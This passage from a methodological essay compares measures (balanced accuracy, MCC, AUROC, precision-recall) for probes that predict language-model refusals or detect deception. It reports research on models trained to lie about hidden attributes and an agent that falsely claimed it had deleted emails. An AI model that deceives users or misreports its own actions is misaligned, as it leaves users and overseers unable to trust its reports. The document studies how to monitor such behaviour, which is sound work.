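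None of the four measures in the simulation accounts for this noise, so the simulation cannot show that balanced accuracy is the best available choice. The argument also applies directly only to probes used to estimate how often a model refuses. For probes that predict individual refusals, the case for balanced accuracy is that its baseline is fixed at 0.5 and that it does not depend on the mix of classes.

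### Errors that do not cost the same

Youden wrote that his index, J, treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is true only when half the cases are positive. J gives equal weight to the two error rates, so an error in the smaller class lowers J more than an error in the larger class. Choosing the threshold with the highest J is the same as minimising total cost on the assumption that a false negative costs (1 − r) / r times as much as a false positive, where r is the proportion of cases that are positive.

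On ConfabQA, balanced accuracy therefore gives one missed refusal by Qwen the same weight as 2.7 false alarms. On PopQA, where Qwen refuses 1.7% of the questions and Llama 62.9%, a missed refusal would have the weight of about 58 false alarms for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. Someone who monitors both models is unlikely to consider the same mistake so much more serious for one than for the other. Smits similarly argues that an oncologist would hardly consider a missed lung tumour less serious in a man just because lung cancer was more common in men.

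If a safety team acts on individual labels, the choice of judge in Collot and colleagues' first case depends on how much harm each type of error does. Judge A misses 16 fewer violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy weights a missed violation 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, because the golden set has 11 harmless responses per violation. Plain accuracy weights the two errors equally. Neither weighting is based on the harm the errors would do to the team.

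Smits objects to using J by default but accepts that it can suit some cases. When a disease is rare and a positive result leads only to a visit to the doctor, a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, and the relative weights J gives the two errors may be about right. Collot and colleagues likewise recommend looking at the confusion matrix and the error rate for each class alongside balanced accuracy. With sensitivity, specificity and the refusal rate, readers can choose their own weights for the two errors.

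### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The other common objection is that balanced accuracy can be high when most of a classifier's positive predictions are false. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a test applied to about 100,000 people, of whom 101 are ill. The test flags 100 of the ill people and 5,000 healthy people. Sensitivity is 0.99, specificity is 0.95 and J is 0.94, yet only 2% of the people flagged are ill.

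They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels when both are written as 0 or 1. In this example it is 0.136. A high coefficient guarantees high sensitivity, specificity and precision, and that most negative predictions are right. A high balanced accuracy guarantees high sensitivity and specificity, but only one of the other two. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, had already recommended the coefficient over accuracy and F1 on similar grounds.

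Chicco and colleagues also derive how the coefficient relates to J:

Matthews coefficient = J × (standard deviation of the true labels) / (standard deviation of the predicted labels)

When several judges label the same golden set, the standard deviation of the true labels is the same for all of them. The Matthews coefficient therefore ranks the judges in the same order as J divided by the standard deviation of a judged label, the ratio that accounts for noise. In Collot and colleagues' first case, the coefficient is 0.43 for judge A and 0.42 for judge B, and in the second it is 0.35 and 0.41. This makes the coefficient a better guide than balanced accuracy for choosing a judge to compare models, provided that the behaviour is about as common in those models as in the golden set.

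The weakness of the Matthews coefficient is that it depends on the base rate. The Qwen probe has a coefficient of 0.74 on ConfabQA. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a refusal rate of 1.7%, it would be 0.33. Chicco and colleagues advise against using the coefficient to compare classifiers from different sources, although their paper's title favours it. In their example, one classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 on a data set with 50% positives, and another has 0.8 for both on a data set with 5% positives. The Matthews coefficient is 0.4 for the weaker classifier and 0.3 for the stronger one, while J is 0.4 for the weaker and 0.6 for the stronger. They recommend J for such comparisons. Comparing probes trained on models with different refusal rates presents the same problem.

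## AUROC

J and balanced accuracy describe a classifier at one threshold, and their values can change with the threshold. AUROC summarises the classifier's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The name comes from radar engineers, who developed the curve during the Second World War.

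### Drawing the curve

Suppose a probe scores eight prompts, and the model refuses three of them and answers five. Begin with a threshold above every score, so that the probe flags nothing, then lower it past one prompt at a time:

| Score of the newly flagged prompt | What the model did | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | refused | 1/3 | 0 |
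| 0.84 | answered | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| 0.71 | refused | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| 0.58 | answered | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | answered | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 0.27 | refused | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.12 | answered | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | answered | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the probe flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. Each refusal moves the curve up by a third, and each answered prompt moves it right by a fifth. A perfect probe's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top, so the area under it would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to refusal, the curve would stay near the diagonal between the two corners, and the area would be about 0.5.

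To find the area here, cut the region under the curve into five vertical strips, one for each answered prompt. Each strip is 0.2 wide and as high as the sensitivity at that point:

area = 0.2 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) = 11/15 = 0.733

### Counting pairs

Comparing prompts two at a time gives the same number. Pairing each of the three refusals with each of the five answered prompts makes 15 pairs. The refusal at 0.93 scores higher than all five answered prompts, the one at 0.71 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.27 scores higher than two. The refusal therefore has the higher score in 11 of the 15 pairs.

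The square that contains the curve can be divided into three rows, one per refusal, and five columns, one per answered prompt, giving 15 equal cells that each stand for one pair. A cell lies under the curve if its refusal has the higher score, because the curve then climbs through the cell's row before crossing its column. The area under the curve is therefore the share of pairs in the right order, which is why the two methods agree. A tie counts as half because the curve then moves up and right together, cutting the pair's cell in half diagonally.

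*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal scan is rated higher than a randomly chosen normal one, counting ties as half. It built on earlier proofs by psychologists. In its example, one reader rated CT scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. An abnormality was present in 51 patients and absent in 58, so there were 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. The reader gave the abnormal scan the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives 0.893, which is exactly the area under the curve drawn from the ratings.

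The pair count is the much older Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, and it equals the area under the ROC curve for score distributions of any shape. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had a slightly larger area, 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference to the coarse rating scale, so ties can slightly lower the AUROC of a classifier that gives only a few distinct scores.

### What the number leaves out

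An AUROC of 0.733 describes a comparison between one refusal and one non-refusal, not the share of the probe's predictions that are right. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags four of the eight prompts, catches two refusals and is right on five prompts, or 62.5%. AUROC also differs from the probability that a flagged prompt is a refusal, which here is 50%. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, object that the paired comparison is hardly relevant to most classification problems, because cases seldom arrive in such pairs. A monitor usually has to judge a single prompt without knowing which kind it is.

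AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all eight of the probe's scores by ten would leave its AUROC at 0.733, but the probe would then flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.633 to 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives a medical example with ADNEX, a model that estimates a woman's risk of cancer. Dividing its estimates by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

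AUROC therefore cannot show whether a probe is calibrated, for instance whether the model refuses about 80% of the prompts that the probe scores at 0.8. The same property makes it possible to compare scores in different units. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' score is a position along a line, not a probability, but its AUROC can be compared with that of a logistic regression on the same prompts.

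AUROC also does not depend on the refusal rate. If each of the five answered prompts became ten prompts with the same score, refusals would fall from 37.5% of the set to 5.7%, but the ROC curve would not change. As with balanced accuracy, a useless classifier scores about 0.5 at any refusal rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, recommends AUROC as its main threshold-free measure and notes this fixed baseline.

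Li tested the stability of AUROC by simulation, training five kinds of classifier on data with different shares of positive cases while keeping the sample size and the relationships between the variables constant. Across 156 scenarios, AUROC varied less than any of the other measures and gave the most stable ranking of the classifiers. Li attributes this to AUROC using every threshold, while the other measures depend on a single one.

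### The link to balanced accuracy

Each threshold corresponds to one point on the ROC curve. On the diagonal, sensitivity equals the false positive rate, so the point's height above the diagonal is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, or J. At a threshold of 0.5, the eight-prompt probe has a sensitivity of 0.667 and a false positive rate of 0.4, so J is 0.267 and balanced accuracy is 0.633.

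A classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no" has just one point between the two corners, joined to them by straight lines. The area under those lines is:

(sensitivity + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The AUROC of yes-or-no predictions equals their balanced accuracy, which is 0.874 for Kazei's probe on Qwen3-1.7B. If a researcher gives the software these predictions instead of the underlying scores, the AUROC it reports will actually be balanced accuracy.

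With the full scores, the two measures usually differ. A simple case is one in which the scores of refusals and non-refusals follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Let d be the distance between their means, in standard deviations, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If one score is drawn from each class, the difference between them is normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the refusal scores higher is therefore:

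AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy lies halfway between the means, where sensitivity and specificity are both Φ(d / 2).

| Distance between means, d | AUROC | Highest balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

An AUROC of 0.92 in one paper and a balanced accuracy of 0.84 in another can therefore describe equally good probes. If the Qwen probe's scores followed this pattern, its sensitivity of 0.830 and specificity of 0.918 would imply a d of about 2.35 and an AUROC of about 0.95.

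### Is the precision-recall curve better for rare refusals?

When one class is rare, many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for sensitivity). The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision at the thresholds where the classifier detects each new positive case. In the eight-prompt example, precision is 1/1 when the probe reaches the first refusal, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, for an average of 0.722.

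*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring the precision-recall area to AUROC on imbalanced data. When there are many negative cases, a classifier can raise many false alarms and still have a low false positive rate, because the rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of negatives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for imbalanced data, also states that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall area is more informative.

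The arithmetic is correct, and it is a reason to report precision at the threshold someone intends to use. It does not make the precision-recall area the better measure for comparing two classifiers. The medical guidance also rejects the claim that AUROC overstates performance on imbalanced data. The precision-recall area tends to be lower because it measures a different quantity.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what that something else is. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positive cases. For each refusal, set the threshold t at its score. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that threshold, F(t) is the "firing rate", the share of all prompts that the classifier flags, and r is the refusal rate. Then:

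AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − r) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

The second line follows from the definition of precision, because the share of flagged prompts that are false alarms is (1 − r) × FPR(t) / F(t). In the eight-prompt example, the false positive rates at the three refusals are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.267, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.267 = 0.733. The firing rates are 1/8, 3/8 and 6/8, and with these the second line gives 0.722 again.

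AUROC therefore gives every false positive the same weight. The precision-recall area gives more weight to false positives at high thresholds, where the classifier seldom fires and F(t) is small. The second theorem shows the effect of correcting a single mistake, defined as a positive case ranked immediately below a negative one. The eight prompts contain two such mistakes, one at scores 0.84 and 0.71 and the other at 0.40 and 0.27. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.733 to 0.800. Swapping the upper pair raises the precision-recall area by 0.111, while swapping the lower pair raises it by 0.033.

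The choice of measure depends on whether mistakes among the highest scores are worse than mistakes lower down. Neither theorem makes it depend on how rare the positive class is. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when mistakes among the highest scores are worse, as when a laboratory picks a few promising molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when no particular use is in view, and also when missing a positive is especially harmful. Their recommendation for harmful misses is weaker, because a measure suited to them would give extra weight to low-scoring positives, and AUROC gives them the same weight as other positives.

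They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim the area under the precision-recall curve is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

### Groups with different refusal rates

The extra weight on high scores matters when a data set combines groups with different base rates. The group with more positive cases usually supplies most of the high scores, so correcting its mistakes raises the precision-recall area more. In the extreme case covered by McDermott and colleagues' third theorem, there are two groups, and one has perfectly calibrated scores and vanishingly few positive cases. The single correction that raises the area most is then almost certainly within the other group.

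One simulation used two equally large groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly changed the ranking in whatever way most improved the chosen measure. When that measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, the 5% group gained much more. In a version where each step chose among 15 random reshufflings of the scores, AUROC within the 1% group fell. When the measure was overall AUROC, AUROC rose in both groups.

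The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public data sets, split by sex or race, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The bias towards the group with more positives was larger where the base rates differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.905 across the eight comparisons. McDermott and colleagues describe the effect as mild and suggest this is because the base rates differed less than in the simulation.

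Models can differ far more than that, as Llama (62.9%) and Qwen (1.7%) did on PopQA. A researcher who used the precision-recall area over both models' prompts to choose settings for a shared classifier would probably favour settings that rank Llama's prompts better, even if they rank Qwen's somewhat worse. AUROC avoids this weighting, but computing it over several models at once causes other problems.

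When each model has its own probe, the third theorem does not apply, but the precision-recall areas are still not comparable. A classifier that guesses at random has an area about equal to the refusal rate, so the baseline on PopQA would be 0.63 for Llama and 0.02 for Qwen. A probe's area also changes with the refusal rate. In the example where each answered prompt becomes ten, AUROC stays at 0.733, but the precision-recall area drops from 0.722 to 0.419.

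One proposed repair is the precision-recall-gain curve, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across subgroups, includes. With b for the base rate, it replaces precision with:

precision gain = (precision − b) / ((1 − b) × precision)

This simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity, so the base rate cancels. The curve also rescales recall by the same formula, but there the base rate does not cancel. The rescaling gives random guessing a fixed baseline of zero but doesn't make the area under the curve fully independent of the refusal rate.

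### Hand's objection

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) criticises AUROC itself, arguing that it implicitly gives the same errors different weights depending on which classifier makes them. The argument starts from the fact that the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a probe's scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is 0.1 when a missed refusal is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.9 when the reverse is true.

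Often nobody knows the costs in advance. A reasonable approach is then to average the loss over a range of plausible cost ratios, choosing the best threshold for each. Hand showed that one way of weighting the cost ratios leads straight to AUROC. If each ratio has a weight equal to how often the classifier gives the score that is the best threshold for that ratio, the average loss is:

2 × r × (1 − r) × (1 − AUROC)

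These weights come from the classifier's scores. Suppose one probe gives scores mostly near 0.1 and 0.9, while another gives scores between 0.4 and 0.6. On this reading, the first probe's AUROC mostly reflects situations where one error is about nine times as serious as the other, and the second's reflects situations where the two errors are nearly equally serious. But how serious a missed refusal is depends on what the refusal was about and who needed to know, not on which probe was used. Hand likened comparing classifiers by AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller without converting the units.

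Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weighting of misclassification costs for every classifier and measures the fraction of a useless classifier's loss that the classifier removes. Its value depends on the class proportions, which Hand accepts as necessary, but this is a drawback for comparisons across models. Hand and Anagnostopoulos have since changed the default weighting to centre on costs that make an error in the rarer class more serious. If models have different refusal rates, this default would give a missed refusal a different cost on each model, which is what Smits objected to in J.

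### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's derivation but rejected its assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn case and treated every relative weighting of the two error rates as equally likely, for all classifiers alike. The expected loss is then:

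1/4 + (1 − AUROC) / 2

This weighting of errors does not depend on the classifier. The result also means that, in a large sample, the average balanced accuracy over thresholds placed between neighbouring cases is 1/4 + AUROC / 2. A perfect probe averages only 0.75, because most of those thresholds are badly placed. For the eight prompts, the nine possible thresholds have an average balanced accuracy of 0.604, close to the 0.617 that the formula gives for large samples.

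Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, answered that drawing a threshold this way amounts to believing that the user is equally likely to flag any share of cases, from almost none to almost all. They agreed that AUROC is coherent if the user will flag a fixed share of cases that is not yet known, as in some medical screening, but considered it unrealistic to treat all shares as equally likely.

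Despite their disagreement, Flach and colleagues regard the pair interpretation as coherent without reference to costs, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos call AUROC a valid and useful measure of how well scores separate two classes. A researcher can therefore, without settling the argument about costs, use AUROC to measure how well a probe's scores separate refusals from non-refusals. AUROC is less useful for choosing a monitor. An operator who expects to review 2% of prompts has little reason to prefer a probe because it would do better if they reviewed half of them.

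## Thresholds, false alarms and why the two measures disagree

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but an operator who uses a probe as a monitor has to choose one. A probe that ranks prompts well can still have low balanced accuracy if the threshold is too high or too low.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report a case of this with probes that detect lies instead of refusals. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it when asked. One, for example, answers as if the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The paper's own probe uses the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The older Apollo probe averages a score over the whole response. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, but the median balanced accuracy was 0.65 for the newer probe and 0.52 for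 the Apollo probe.

If the scores of lies and honest answers followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. The newer probe came close to that. The Apollo probe ranked the answers about as well, but its balanced accuracy at the chosen threshold was barely better than chance. Cooney and colleagues had set both thresholds so that each probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses to everyday instructions. This rule had worked for the Apollo probe on models that were merely prompted to lie, where its AUROC was 0.91 and its balanced accuracy was 0.85.

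### The best threshold for balanced accuracy

The best threshold for balanced accuracy is the refusal rate. To see why, suppose that a test set has N prompts, that the model refuses a share r of them, and that the probe's scores are accurate probabilities, so that the model refuses a share p of the prompts with score p. Flagging one such prompt has two expected effects:

gain in sensitivity = p / (r × N)

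loss in specificity = (1 − p) / ((1 − r) × N)

Suppose a prompt has probability p of being refused and the overall refusal rate is r. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on refusals and the accuracy on non-refusals, so the expected gain from flagging the prompt is proportional to p / r and the expected loss to (1 − p) / (1 − r). Flagging therefore raises balanced accuracy if p × (1 − r) > r × (1 − p), which simplifies to p > r. For plain accuracy, the gain is proportional to p and the loss to 1 − p, so the best threshold is 0.5 at any refusal rate.

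Equivalently, the probe should flag a prompt if its score is more common among refusals than among non-refusals. This rule does not depend on the refusal rate, which is why the best threshold for two equally spread normal distributions is halfway between their means. Other measures have more complicated rules. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) shows that the best threshold generally depends on the measure, the class proportions and the distribution of scores in each class.

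Li found the same pattern in simulations that varied both the threshold and the prevalence (the share of positive cases). Balanced accuracy was high when the two roughly matched and low otherwise, while AUROC was the same at every threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* therefore warns that if doctors choose a threshold for clinical reasons, a model with distorted probabilities can have a higher balanced accuracy than one with the true probabilities. This happens when the distortion moves decisions closer to those that maximise balanced accuracy. The true probabilities are guaranteed to do at least as well on average only if the threshold equals the prevalence. For plain accuracy, the threshold must be 0.5.

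### What the default of 0.5 does

The usual default threshold of 0.5 suits plain accuracy, but it lowers balanced accuracy when the refusal rate is far from 50%.

Kazei reports an AUROC of 0.944 for the probe on Qwen3-1.7B. Two normal distributions with the same spread have this AUROC if their means are 2.25 standard deviations apart. The table shows how a calibrated probe with scores distributed this way would perform at different refusal rates. Its ability to rank prompts is the same in every row.

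| Refusal rate | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy with the threshold at the refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 0.863 | 0.870 |
| 50.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 26.8% | 75.1% | 94.2% | 0.847 | 0.870 |
| 10.0% | 55.9% | 98.2% | 0.771 | 0.870 |
| 1.7% | 24.9% | 99.8% | 0.624 | 0.870 |

At a refusal rate of 1.7%, the probe's estimated probability of refusal exceeds 0.5 only when the evidence is very strong, so a threshold of 0.5 misses three quarters of the refusals. A researcher who left the threshold at 0.5 and compared balanced accuracies would conclude that refusals are much harder to predict on a model that rarely refuses. Lowering the threshold to 0.017 would raise balanced accuracy from 0.624 to 0.870 but reduce plain accuracy from 98.6% to 87.0%.

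Real scores only roughly follow this pattern. At Kazei's refusal rate of 26.8%, the table gives 0.847, but the real probe scored 0.874, so the default threshold probably lowered its score only a little.

A researcher who moves the threshold should choose it on the training prompts or a separate validation set. Choosing the threshold that does best on the test prompts inflates balanced accuracy, because part of the improvement comes from chance features of those prompts. The problem is worst for models that seldom refuse, because a handful of refusals can determine the threshold.

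### Weighting the rarer class

Many researchers train with class weights instead of moving the threshold. They usually weight each refusal by (1 − r) / r, so that refusals and non-refusals count equally in total. For Qwen on ConfabQA, the weight would be 2.7.

This has nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. Refusals now count in the fitting as if they were 2.7 times as common, which multiplies the estimated odds of refusal by 2.7. A prompt with an unweighted probability of 0.268 has odds of 0.366, and multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. Flagging prompts above 0.5 with the weighted probe is therefore the same as flagging prompts above the refusal rate with the unweighted one. In the logistic formula, the weighting adds ln(2.7), or about 1, to the constant b and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

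The match is exact only if the logistic formula fits the data and there are plenty of examples. With a few hundred prompts or a poor fit, class weights can also change the probe's direction, which may change the AUROC slightly. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues prove in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, both methods approach the best possible balanced accuracy as the training data grows. Training on equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals works like class weights, but it discards some examples from the more common class.

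Class weights change what the scores mean. For a model that refuses 1.7% of prompts, a score of 0.5 after weighting indicates a 1.7% chance of refusal rather than an even chance.

### Four models that predict their own refusals

In Gondil's study, models wrote predictions of whether they would refuse a request. They differed both in how well they distinguished refusal from compliance and in how readily they predicted refusal. The 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and range from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, so each model made 900 predictions, and it rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The model later received the actual requests, and an automated classifier sorted its replies into full or partial refusal, or full or partial compliance. The study counted partial refusals as refusals, and this choice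 affects the ranking of the models.

Gondil analysed the predictions with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. It has two main quantities. In the formulas, z converts a rate into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

d-prime = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

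D-prime is the distance d between the two score distributions, so it measures how well the model tells refusals from non-refusals. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions. A negative criterion means the model leans towards predicting refusal.

Gondil reports d-prime, the criterion and accuracy, but not balanced accuracy. Solving the two formulas for the rates recovers it:

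z(sensitivity) = d-prime / 2 − criterion

z(false positive rate) = −d-prime / 2 − criterion

For Claude Sonnet 4, these are 2.175 and −1.335, corresponding to a sensitivity of 98.5% and a false positive rate of 9.1%. The first three rows below are Gondil's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
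| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| D-prime | 3.51 | 3.25 | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Criterion | −0.42 | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 99.4% |
| False positive rate | 9.1% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 21.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.947 | 0.939 | 0.881 | 0.889 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.950 |

Sonnet 4.5 has higher accuracy than Sonnet 4 but slightly lower balanced accuracy, and the same is true of GPT-5.2 compared with Llama. D-prime gives a third order, with Llama second. Llama's predictions seem to separate the requests it will refuse from the rest quite well, but it predicts refusal far too often. Its threshold lowers its balanced accuracy by six points, whereas none of the other models loses more than about one.

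The ranking of the two Claude models reverses because they make different kinds of error. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and missed 3 refusals. Based on the recovered rates, Sonnet 4.5 probably made about 17 false alarms and missed about 21 refusals. Sonnet 4.5 therefore made fewer errors overall but missed more refusals, which balanced accuracy weights more heavily because they are the smaller class. The gap of 0.008 is smaller than the sampling error, so it does not show that Sonnet 4 is the better predictor.

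The other reversal is doubtful for a different reason. Given the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, the formula for accuracy also yields the refusal rate:

r = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

This gives refusal rates of about 27% for Sonnet 4, 24% for Sonnet 4.5 and 39% for GPT-5.2. The published error counts for Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 roughly agree with these rates. For Llama, the formula gives about 8%, which does not fit Gondil's table of accuracy by type of request. In that table, Llama's predictions were right 68.7% of the time on requests it almost always answered and 98.9% of the time on requests it almost always refused. Few requests fell in between. For the average to be 80.0%, nearly four in ten requests must belong to the second group, which Llama refused at least 80% of the time, so its overall refusal rate must have been at least 30%.

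At least one of Llama's published figures must therefore be wrong. If the table is right, Llama's false positive rate was about 31% and its balanced accuracy about 0.84, which puts it behind GPT-5.2 again. Readers could tell which figures are wrong if the paper had included the four confusion matrix counts for each model.

The type of request also affects all of these numbers. GPT-5.2's d-prime was 1.78 on requests that it almost always answered, but only 0.51 on requests that it refused 20% to 40% of the time. Sonnet 4's error rate was highest, at 20.7%, on "likely harmful" requests, which the models refused 57% of the time. It was 9.0% on borderline requests, which the models almost never refused. A test set with more likely harmful requests would have lowered Sonnet 4's scores.

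### When a high AUROC hides a low hit rate

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that catches fewer than one in five cases at a strict threshold. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and put pressure on them, for example by making a tool fail. A judge model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the relevant emails.

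The probe looks for false claims of this sort. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts of Gemini's runs through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression on that model's activations. The probe therefore detects deception in a finished transcript, using the activations of a model that is reading it. It does not predict what Gemini will do. These are the results for the 37 runs with false claims:

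| Limit on the false positive rate | Runs caught | Hit rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 0.98 |

The balanced accuracies are calculated from the other columns. They range from poor to nearly perfect, although the probe and its AUROC are the same throughout.

The identity from McDermott and colleagues equates an AUROC of 0.979 with an average false positive rate of 2.1% at the scores of the positive cases. A threshold low enough to catch a typical false claim also flags about 2% of the negatives. A 1% limit on false positives requires a higher threshold, so most of the false claims score below it. An AUROC close to 1 can therefore go with a low hit rate when the operator can tolerate fewer false alarms than the average implies.

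With only 37 positive runs, the 95% interval around the 56.8% hit rate extends from about 41% to 71%. The hit rate is also the share of whole runs with at least one alarm, while the false positive rate is the share of single turns that raise a false alarm. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would put at least one false alarm in 28% of honest runs of that length. The true figure would be lower if the false alarms cluster in a few runs. Someone who has to investigate each flagged run would need the rate per run, so the balanced accuracies in the table are optimistic for that use.

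### A threshold that was hard to reproduce

A hit rate at a fixed false positive rate depends on the exact threshold, and small differences in method can change the hit rate a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed the Apollo probe, reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the published result only by following the released code where it differed from the paper's description.

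The probe scores every token in a response, and the response's score is the average of its token scores. To allow 1% false positives, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the harmless responses' scores. The released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. With the threshold corrected, the hit rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

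The direction of the change is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages, so the pooled threshold should be too strict and the correction should raise the hit rate. One possible explanation is that long responses supply most of the tokens. A few short harmless responses with high averages would then barely affect the pooled percentile but would raise the corrected threshold.

The correction does not change how the probe ranks the responses, so the AUROC stays the same. AUROC is therefore easier to reproduce than a hit rate, but it would not have revealed the error. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves found that thresholds were unstable and that choices such as the layer greatly changed the hit rate. Anyone who reports a hit rate should therefore state which cases set the threshold and whether the percentile is taken over tokens, responses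 or whole conversations.

### Precision at a given refusal rate

Even with a reliable threshold, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often the model refuses. Precision follows from sensitivity, the false positive rate and the refusal rate:

precision = r × sensitivity / [r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × false positive rate]

The table applies the sensitivity (83.0%) and false positive rate (8.2%) of Kazei's Qwen probe to 1,000 prompts at three refusal rates: 26.8% (ConfabQA), 1.7% (Qwen on PopQA) and 62.9% (Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA). It assumes that the sensitivity and false positive rate would stay the same in the other settings, which nobody has tested for this probe.

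| Refusal rate | Refusals | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7% | 17 | 14 | 81 | 15% |
| 26.8% | 268 | 222 | 60 | 79% |
| 62.9% | 629 | 522 | 30 | 94% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.874 in all three rows, but about six in seven alarms in the top row are false.

A flag from this probe multiplies the odds of refusal by about 10, the ratio of its sensitivity to its false positive rate. When the model refuses a quarter of prompts, it will probably refuse a flagged one. When it refuses 1 in 59, a flagged prompt has only about a one in seven chance of refusal. For half of the flags to be correct at that lower refusal rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.4% with no loss of sensitivity.

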